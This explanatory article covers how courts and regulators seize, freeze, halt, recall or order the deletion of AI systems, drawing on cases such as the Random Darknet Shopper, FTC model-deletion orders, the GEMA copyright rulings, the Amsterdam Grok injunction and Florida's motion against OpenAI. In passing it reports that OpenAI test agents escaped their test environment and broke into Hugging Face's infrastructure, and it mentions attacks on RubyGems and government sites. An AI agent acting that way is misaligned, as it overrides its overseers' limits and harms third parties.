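# Legal Seizure of AI Systems: How Courts and Regulators Can Confiscate, Withdraw or Destroy an AI, and Why Advanced AI Is Treated Differently

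## What can be seized when the object is an AI system

Seizing an AI system means taking it, or control of it, from its holder under legal authority. An AI system consists of a trained model and the software, hardware, accounts and tools through which it operates. An authority might take any of these, and they often sit in different places under different owners. Courts, police and regulators mostly rely on general powers over property, trade secrets, consumer protection, product safety and exports. Newer statutes address AI by name, and some keep their strictest rules for advanced AI, which lawmakers define by computing power, cost, capability or developer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States grants a power to halt a system already in operation.

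In an early case of police seizing autonomous software, Swiss police took the Random Darknet Shopper, a work by the art collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik, in January 2015. Each week the program spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a randomly chosen item from a hidden online market. It had the seller post the item to the Kunst Halle St. Gallen, a gallery that showed the purchases from October 2014 until 11 January 2015. They included a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a scan of a Hungarian passport. The sixth order was ten ecstasy pills from Germany, according to EPFL's exhibition text *Random Darknet Shopper*.

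On the morning after the show closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the whole work, and the police also took the artists' computer, which housed the bot. Weisskopf told Christie (2017), in *Why did Swiss police arrest an algorithm?*, that the officials had no search warrant and the scene was chaotic. Andreas Baumann, a spokesman for the prosecutor's office, told Vice that the police had heard about the drugs on the Friday evening and obtained a seizure order on the Monday morning. Both accounts may be right, since a seizure order is different from a search warrant. Baumann also said that the police came for the ecstasy and had no suspect yet.

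Three months later the office returned everything except the pills. According to the artists' account in Dazed's *Police release MDMA buying online art bot without charge*, the other items stayed sealed throughout, while the authorities tested the pills, found MDMA and destroyed them. Prosecutors never charged either artist, Vice reported that April, although the two had spent three months expecting a case for drug possession. There were therefore no charges to clear, although the artists wrote that they and the bot "have been cleared of all charges" and headlines described the robot as arrested. The order that ended the matter, as the artists quoted it, accepted possession of the ecstasy as a reasonable means of starting a public debate. Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the St. Gallen authorities, gave a simpler reason in remarks that The Washington Times (2015) reprinted, saying that the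 pills were safe where they were and that the artists never meant to sell or swallow them.

The seizure did not require a conviction of the artists or the software. Swiss criminal procedure, as the St.Galler Gerichte (2013) explained in a case about a car, lets authorities seize objects belonging to an accused person or a third party if forfeiture, the permanent transfer of seized property to the state, is likely to follow. The pills fit that rule easily, but the computer fits it less well, and the artists said the prosecutors were interested only in the pills.

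### The parts of an AI system

The Random Darknet Shopper was simple, since a program that chooses at random needs no trained model. In an interview for Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Weisskopf called such bots autonomous but "not intelligent". A current AI system has more parts, and control over them is usually divided. As Perez points out, the developer, the company that deploys the system and the operator of the computers can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it.

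The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, come closest to being the AI itself. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If an authority seizes one copy, it gets a working model, but the holder keeps any others. Seizing every copy would end the model, at least until someone trained another. An open-weight model has no single holder to seize it from, because anyone may download the weights.

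Code is the ordinary software around the weights. Some of it trains the model, some loads and runs the model, and in an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) some connects the model to tools such as a browser or a payment service. Removing the code interrupts the service, but the weights survive, and programmers can rewrite the code. In the Swiss case the code was the entire bot, and Christie observed that building an identical copy would not have been hard.

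Seizing training data does not disable a model that has already been trained on it, though it makes retraining harder and may preserve evidence. Everalbum, a photo app company, collected its users' pictures without proper consent and trained a face-recognition model on them. Destroying only the pictures would have left the company with the model, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the company to delete the model as well.

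Chips are the part most like ordinary goods, because nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Removing them stops whatever was running on them and deprives the owner of the computing power, but the weights can still run on other hardware if a copy exists elsewhere. Seizure is more difficult when a developer rents its computing power, because the chips belong to a third party and other customers may be using the same machines.

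An authority can also leave all of these in place and cut off the running service, so that users lose access at once but the developer keeps the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It still had the models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Such an order stops only the service that its addressee controls, so a copy of the weights running on someone else's servers would be unaffected.

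The remaining part is the user accounts: logins, access keys and sources of money. Seizing these may shut out only one customer of a chatbot, but it can matter more for an agent, because revoking its credentials removes its means of acting while leaving the model untouched. Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and the agent may have other accounts. The people affected by an agent may also not know who runs it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

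### Five kinds of measure

An authority can take possession of any of these parts, freeze it, order that its use stop, bar it from the market, or order its destruction. Everyday speech does not distinguish between these measures, though they leave the owner in very different positions.

Seizure in the strict sense means taking possession of an object. The police or a court holds it, and the owner loses it permanently only if it is forfeited. The Swiss artists, for example, got their computer back.

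A freeze keeps something as it is. Sealing did this in St. Gallen, where the prosecutors held the artwork but could not touch it until a judge had heard the owners' objections. American law has a digital equivalent in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets. A court that has seized a storage medium must keep it off every network until the hearing, unless both sides consent, and must prohibit copies. A freeze can also work remotely. In Blue Star Land, a case described in Holland & Knight's *Examining Ex Parte Pre-Trial Seizures Under DTSA*, the court told the US Marshal to take devices and passwords and to temporarily change the passwords of any cloud storage that held the disputed information. A similar order could lock a developer out of the account where its weights are stored, though the cloud company would still have the data on its machines.

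A stop order forbids the owner to use an AI system but lets the owner keep it. For example, an order of February 2024 bars the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. A stop order from a court is an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, backed by penalties. An emergency shutdown order is an authority's command that a running AI system stop at once. Stop orders work only if the owner obeys, willingly or under threat, whereas removing a hard drive does not depend on the owner's obedience.

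Barring a system from the market limits who may supply it or operate it commercially. Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and recall brings back or disables what customers already have. California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise kept its cars and software. Recall can be milder still when the product is software. In December 2023, the federal recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature consisted of an over-the-air update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

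Finally, destruction is meant to be irreversible. For AI, it takes the form of a model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, usually issued because of how the model was built. Everalbum had to delete any model or algorithm it had developed even partly from its users' biometric data. The company did the deleting itself and confirmed it in a statement under penalty of perjury, whereas the authorities in St. Gallen held the ecstasy pills and could watch them being destroyed.

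Authorities can combine these measures. Rite Aid was ordered to delete the models it already had, and its five-year ban kept it from buying another system to replace them.

### How courts and regulators act

A court acts only when someone applies to it. In an ordinary civil case, the system's owner is told of the application and responds before the judge decides. Even an applicant seeking an injunction before trial must show more than a possibility of irreparable harm, because the US Supreme Court has called the "possibility" standard too lenient. The process takes time and depends on a claimant who knows about the harm and can afford to sue.

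Courts sometimes authorize a seizure before the owner can object, as with a search warrant. Under Rule 41, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, a judge issues the warrant if an officer's sworn statement or other information shows probable cause, and officers must carry it out within 14 days at most. The owner can afterwards file a motion for the return of the property. A company that says someone has stolen its trade secret can obtain a seizure order without notice only in extraordinary circumstances. It must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary injunction and, if warned, would destroy, move or hide the material. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days, unless those affected agree to another date, and the company must prove its case there. The trade-secret statute does not mention AI, but it appears to protect weights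 that a developer keeps confidential.

A regulator can act without going to court first if a statute gives it that power. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft by its own order, before any investigation had established the cause. The order took effect immediately and exempted only planes already in the air. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, when it could specify the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez treats this as the model of an emergency halt because the order removed a whole class of automated machines from service on preliminary evidence and required proof of a fix before they could return.

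Court review comes later and may not resolve much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a district court blocked the suspension as too sweeping. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the original order. By then the halt had already hurt the industry. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

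A regulator may be able to take some steps itself but need a court for others. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, but cannot close the site and can only recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. The FTC required Everalbum to delete its models through an order of its own, but used a federal court order for Rite Aid's. The larger gap for AI is that no US regulator has a power over AI systems in general equivalent to the aviation agency's power over aircraft.

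### Why software differs from a car or a drug

The St. Gallen decision of 2013 concerned a Swiss rule that lets a court forfeit a car after a reckless and serious traffic offence, if losing the car would keep the driver from committing more. The rule depends on the driver no longer having the car once the state takes it. Likewise, nobody else had the ecstasy pills once the authorities had seized them.

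Authorities can seize software without stopping its owner from using it. Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure counts information as property and lets a warrant authorise either the seizure of storage media or the copying of what is on them. Officers can therefore carry out a warrant by copying a model's weights while the developer keeps running the model. This is an advantage for gathering evidence, because the investigation need not close the business, but it does not disable the system.

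An American court seized a computer file in Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka, a dispute over a list of business contacts. After the defendant failed to appear at a hearing, the court sent the US Marshal to copy the list to a storage medium and delete it from the defendant's computer, as Five Minute Law's *Did the federal trade secret statute's new ex parte seizure remedy live up to the hype?* recounts. This gave the court custody of the list but removed it only from that computer. A second copy on another machine would have defeated the order. An order to seize an AI system's weights could fail in the same way, because weights are also files.

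The choice of legal route therefore depends a good deal on which part of the system an authority wants to reach. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists two American powers beyond those in the cases above. Export rules can require a licence to send software and data abroad, as well as goods. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency. Its wording may cover computers and servers, though Bullock and colleagues judged its use unlikely. The table includes only law in force, so it omits the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

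| Legal route | Who orders it | Parts it can reach | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal search warrant (US) | Judge, at the request of an officer or prosecutor | Chips and storage devices; copies of weights, code and data | Possession, or copying alone |
| Seizure with a view to forfeiture (Switzerland) | Criminal authorities | Computers and other objects; money | Possession, possibly permanent |
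| Trade-secret seizure (US) | Court, at the request of the secret's owner | Devices that hold allegedly stolen weights, code or data | Possession and freeze |
| Injunction | Court | Running service; any use of the model | Stop |
| FTC order (US) | FTC, or a court at its request | Weights, code and training data; use of the system | Destruction, sometimes with a ban on use |
| Product and transport safety law | Regulator | Systems running in vehicles and aircraft | Stop, withdrawal or recall |
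| Export controls (US) | Commerce Department | Chips, weights and code going abroad; access by foreign nationals | Restriction on supply |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) (US) | President, in a national emergency | Electronic devices, possibly servers | Possession or stop |

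## Court orders to take, freeze, restrict or destroy an AI system

### Warrants and forfeiture

Criminal investigators usually gain access to AI systems with an ordinary search warrant. In January 2024 the FBI searched the home and cloud accounts of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft two years later.

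The US government needs forfeiture to keep seized property permanently. Criminal forfeiture is part of a defendant's sentence, so it requires a conviction. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, and requires no conviction. In the usual civil procedure, the agency notifies the owner within 60 days of the seizure. If the owner files a claim, the government has 90 days to sue or return the property. If it sues, it must prove that the property is more likely than not forfeitable. If it alleges that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must also prove a substantial connection between the property and the crime. Some customs and export seizures follow other rules that favour the government more.

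The federal hacking statute makes any personal property used in a violation forfeitable. Servers running an AI agent would qualify if a person had sent the agent to break into a network. The case is much weaker when an agent breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because the statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. The government must still prove that a crime took place if it sues the server instead of its owner.

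The US government has seized AI chips on simpler grounds. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had taken more than $50 million in Nvidia chips and cash in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and the Texas company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The department said they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors, which train and run large models, between October 2024 and May 2025. The offence was shipping the chips without a licence, so prosecutors did not need to show that any model was dangerous.

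Domain names are even easier to take, because the company that manages an address can redirect it under a court order, wherever the servers are. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two domains used by a Russian network of fake accounts on the social media platform X. The operators created the fake personas with AI-assisted software called Meliorator and needed email addresses at those domains to register the accounts. Investigators also obtained warrants to search 968 accounts, and X suspended the accounts it had identified, but the operators presumably still had Meliorator. All of these seizures took things used with a model rather than the model itself, and no government appears to have taken the weights of a large model through forfeiture.

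### Whether a model is an infringing copy

Copyright law offers a more direct route to the weights. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court may impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit, along with the plates, masters and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. After a final judgment, it may order the same objects destroyed or otherwise disposed of.

A copyright owner can argue that a model is itself a copy. The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, including methods invented later, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work with the aid of a machine. If a short prompt makes a model produce a newspaper story almost word for word, the story must be in the weights in some form, and the disk that holds the weights seems to fit the definition. The owner can also argue that the model is an article for making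 copies, like a printing plate, because it produces infringing text. This argument needs less proof about what the weights contain.

Developers reply that weights record statistical patterns across a huge amount of material, and that a model generates its output afresh. They can add that memorising a few articles would make the model a copy of only those articles. The comparison with a plate is also weaker than it looks, because a plate for a pirated novel prints only that novel, whereas a general-purpose model also writes software and answers medical questions, which makes it more like a photocopier. And if training was fair use, an exception in American law for certain unlicensed uses, the developer did not infringe by training the model, even if its later outputs infringe.

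The US Copyright Office took a middle position in May 2025, saying that the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the works in dispute. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick had let a group of artists suing the developer Stability AI pursue the theory that an image model is an infringing copy. At that stage of the case, the court had to assume that the facts the artists alleged were true.

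In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week about whether a model's weights can contain copies of copyrighted works. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because its chatbot, ChatGPT, reproduced lyrics by Reinhard Mey, Herbert Grönemeyer and other songwriters in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised them. According to the headnotes to Munich Regional Court I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), memorisation is a reproduction because the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly.

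TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains the reasoning behind that conclusion. The matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. German law already treated compressed files and thumbnails as reproductions, although neither resembles a traditional copy, and on this reasoning weights differ little from bits on a hard drive. OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that the exception covers compiling the training data but not the training itself.

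OpenAI appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the court misunderstood the technology, because models do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. That is hard to reconcile with near-verbatim lyrics appearing after a simple prompt. Wyczik makes the better objection in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that the mining exception loses much of its purpose if unintended memorisation counts as infringement. An appeal court could accept that the lyrics are in the weights and still rule for OpenAI on that ground.

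In the English case, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images, because its weights do not contain or reproduce them. This ruling contradicts the Munich one less directly than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests, because the two claimants argued different things. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training, which took place outside Britain, and argued that Stability had in effect imported an unlawful article. That argument did not depend on the weights storing any photograph, whereas GEMA's whole case was that the lyrics were stored in the weights. The Munich court might well have ruled the same way as the English one on a model that had memorised nothing. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

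The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA typed in each song's lyrics, title and style but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno objected that the songs were unrecognisable in the output, that the weights held only general patterns and that American fair use protected its training. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled mostly for GEMA and forbade Suno to copy the songs in the United States to train a music model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or detention of up to six months. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported that the judgment was not final and that OpenAI's appeal was also undecided that day.

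According to the law firm CMS, GEMA sought an injunction, information and damages, but not the destruction of OpenAI's model. German copyright law allows an owner to demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate, so holding that weights contain copies makes such a demand possible. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might comply with the existing order by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining future versions. Filters may not be enough, because they keep the lyrics out of the outputs but leave them in the weights, where the court located one of the infringements.

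### Demands for destruction in American copyright cases

In its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction, under section 503, of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". Taken literally, that would include every model OpenAI had trained on Times articles, however small a share of the training data those articles made up.

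In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might show users obtaining Times articles. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Such a freeze does not restrict the model, but it illustrates a practical difficulty with destruction, because the model and its data are evidence until the litigation ends.

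The largest example of destruction by agreement is the settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic. A group of authors had sued Anthropic for using their books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and its copies of them, except where it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy its models, which was consistent with Alsup's ruling that the training was lawful.

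However, American law on training is not uniform. Ross Intelligence used editorial summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool, and in 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against it. The judges explicitly said that this was not a case about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, but copyright lawyers expect claimants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The ruling may help establish infringement when a claimant wants a model destroyed, but it offers less guidance on the remedy because Ross had closed in 2021 and had no business left to disrupt.

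### Recovering stolen weights

A developer whose weights are stolen may want the model back or out of a rival's hands. The American trade-secret statute, at 18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(2), lets it ask a court for a seizure without notice to the holder. The developer must show a danger that the holder would evade an injunction and hide the material, that it faces immediate and irreparable injury, and that it will probably prove the theft. Its own harm must outweigh the harm to the holder's legitimate interests, and substantially outweigh any harm to third parties. It must also describe what officers should take and, as far as it reasonably can, where it is. Any seizure the court orders must be the narrowest that will achieve its purpose. Officers carry out the seizure, and the developer may not take part.

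These conditions are easier to meet for a laptop than for a data centre. The target must have "actual possession" of both the secret and the property, but a thief who keeps weights on rented servers has only an account, while the cloud company has the machines. Taking those machines could also interrupt other customers, whose interests count heavily in the test. The Blue Star Land court avoided this problem by having the passwords changed.

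The statute is harder to apply to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model contains no copy of the original's weights, and the original developer may have sold the outputs itself. The developer would have to show that the outputs revealed a secret and that the rival obtained them improperly. The statute does not cover the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer has published them.

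Companies can often rely on a less drastic order than a seizure. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, accused the engineer Xuechen Li of taking confidential material when leaving for OpenAI. A federal judge issued a temporary order requiring Li to hand over devices and accounts for inspection. An identifiable former employee with a career to protect is likely to obey such an order, unlike an anonymous hacker abroad.

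### The Amsterdam order against Grok

The strongest court restriction on a widely used AI system so far came through an ordinary injunction. In late December 2025, xAI and X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures posted on X with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It served its lawsuit on 24 February 2026 and obtained a court order 30 days later.

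The companies told the court that they had fixed the problem in January. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) records that Offlimits answered with a test from 9 March, in which its staff gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether he had consented. The judge contrasted this with a letter in which the companies' lawyers had categorically denied that Grok could still produce such material. The judge's reasoning places the letter and the test on the same day, but the judgment's statement of facts dates the letter to 6 March, which makes little difference to the argument.

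Offlimits also produced a sexualised picture of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14. The judge did not decide whether that picture was illegal and relied on weaknesses in the defence. The companies said both that Grok could not generate child abuse material and that nobody could guarantee complete prevention. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited, so they had little basis for the first claim. It was also unclear why their January measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not in its standalone app.

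In practice, Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and the companies then had to dispel it. This helps anyone seeking an order against an AI system, because an outsider can test a chatbot's output but cannot inspect how its filters work.

The companies also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that an injunction does not depend on who is liable for an image, and that xAI is the right party to prevent the abuse because it controls what Grok can do. The legal grounds were conventional. Digitally undressing a real person without consent breaches the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and making it possible to generate child pornography breaches the general duty of care in Dutch civil law.

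The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. It also forbids xAI to produce or offer child pornography in the Netherlands. X's American and Irish companies may not offer Grok on X while it violates these bans, though only the ban on undressing real people applies to the American company. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge observed that the companies would pay nothing if the function was impossible to use, as they claimed.

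Sources disagree about whether this order amounts to a worldwide ban. Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reported that the judge had refused to impose one, and the order's text protects only people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) replied that xAI can comply only by removing the function everywhere, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The order is therefore not a worldwide ban, but it may have the effect of one, at least until xAI finds a way to identify Dutch residents.

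xAI kept its model and every lawful use of it. The cap also means that a company willing to spend €10 million could ignore the order for longer than the 100 days it takes to reach that sum, unless Offlimits went back to court. Its director, Robbert Hoving, expected an appeal and said that higher penalties could follow if these proved too low, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits* reported.

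Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, has brought a claim asking the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. A judge who granted the order would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, and perhaps decide again whenever xAI changed the model.

### Florida's attempt to stop new models

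On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, moved for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and outside approval. The injunction would also require OpenAI to withhold ChatGPT from minors in Florida and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI would have to warn users each time they log in and stop describing ChatGPT as safe, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT could no longer refer to itself in the first person or prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

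The motion is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleged deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design, and wanted the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in September for lack of jurisdiction.

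In the motion, Uthmeier relies heavily on OpenAI's conduct and statements. The incidents he lists include the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and attempts to hack US government websites (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He also cites Altman's calls for governments to act, and argues that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

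The state's main legal advantage is the test it proposes. Uthmeier argues that Florida need show only a substantial likelihood of winning when it enforces a statute that expressly provides for injunctions, as its consumer-protection act does. Under this test, the state would not have to prove irreparable harm, which is often the hardest thing for a private claimant to prove.

Even on that test, the ban on development looks like the weakest request. Proof that OpenAI misled parents would support an order to stop misleading them, but it would give little support for an order against training another model, which the company would probably do outside Florida. The request as reported also doesn't specify who would give the approval or by what standard, while Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The requests about minors are easier to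 define and closer to the original complaint.

OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Under a court-ordered halt, the company could not decide for itself when to resume. The court does not appear to have ruled; Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no decision.

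### Choosing between destruction and a milder remedy

Section 503 says that a court "may" order destruction, so American judges do not order it automatically after finding infringement. For a permanent injunction, the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in eBay v. MercExchange requires the claimant to show that it has suffered irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would not harm the public interest. Destroying a general-purpose model would be difficult to justify under that test, because lawful users would lose it along with infringing ones, and Bartz suggests that the parties can put a price on each work.

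Copyright owners have a serious argument for destruction. If a developer can copy first and pay later, damages work like a licence the owner never agreed to grant, and the developer keeps the advantage it gained. Unlike filters, destroying the system would remove that advantage, and the prospect of destruction might persuade developers to buy licences before training.

The New York Times was on the other side of this argument in New York Times v. Tasini (2001). The Supreme Court held that the paper and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. The publishers had warned that a ruling for the writers would leave gaps in the historical record, but the Court said that an injunction need not follow, since the parties might agree on payment and courts could devise other remedies. OpenAI could make a similar argument against an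 injunction over its models.

Two decisions by the California judge Eumi Lee illustrate how much the breadth of a request matters. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on song lyrics while music publishers pursued a lawsuit, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm and that the scope of their request was unclear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Lee stopped OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, after finding that a company of that name would probably win its trademark case. OpenAI could comply with this order by renaming a feature, and the public could check whether it had done so.

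No court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large general-purpose model. The deletion orders the FTC has obtained concern narrower systems such as face recognition. A judge would probably find it easier to order the destruction of a small model built only to undress people in photographs than of one like Grok, because the small model would have few lawful users.

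## Regulators' orders to delete models built on unlawful data

Privacy and consumer-protection regulators have made companies destroy trained models, as the FTC did with Everalbum, but they have not always done so. In its 2019 settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data, the FTC let the companies keep the algorithms they had trained on that data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

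### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and sorting photos. It told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the company switched it on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum combined faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to train the face recognition it sold to other businesses. The FTC treated the broken promises as deception under section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

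The settlement became final in May 2021. Under its terms, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, which are strings of numbers describing a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them. Within the same 90 days it had to destroy all "Affected Work Product". The order's definition of that term covers every model or algorithm that the company had built, "in whole or in part", with biometric data from Ever's users. The company had to swear to each deletion separately. It could keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit required it to preserve, but had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after that duty ended.

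Because the definition includes the words "in part", Everalbum had to delete even a model trained mostly on public photos if some of the faces came from Ever. Unlike the clause on embeddings, the definition makes no exception for users who had agreed to face recognition, so it would have covered even a model trained only on those users' faces. That goes beyond the wrong the FTC alleged. The agency could get such terms because Everalbum agreed to them, without admitting the allegations, and gave up its right to challenge the order in court.

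The order allowed Everalbum to stay in the face-recognition business. The company could train new models on its users' faces if it first explained this to them outside the privacy policy and obtained their express consent, and it could still use other people's photos lawfully. The FTC agreed to release the company's compliance report, a decision the World Privacy Forum welcomed in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. In the report, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC that it had made the deletions and sworn to them. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement. It was selling face recognition that it said was trained on public datasets, consenting employees and purchased images, and it described this technology as among the highest ranked in the world. If so, the company remained competitive after deleting its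 old models.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The FTC issued its first model deletion order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz that falsely promised not to take their names. The FTC told it to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from them. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

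In March 2022 the FTC used a deletion order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children. The companies had allegedly collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that the companies had to delete that information and any models or algorithms developed with it, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC can fine a company for a first violation of the children's privacy law, but not for a first violation of section 5, which is why Everalbum had paid nothing.

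Two orders followed in 2023. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had to delete algorithms and other products derived from customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Edmodo, a maker of school software, had to delete models developed with pupils' data. Amazon also had to delete children's data and voice recordings that year in a case over its voice assistant Alexa, but CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* does not count this as a case of full model deletion. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), counts at least nine settlements with model deletion after Cambridge Analytica.

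The Rite Aid order of February 2024 extended the measure to a case about how a company used an AI system, whereas earlier cases concerned how a company had obtained its data. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition from outside suppliers to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and other data it had collected or used in connection with the system, along with any models derived even partly from them, and to ask third parties that had received the data to do the same.

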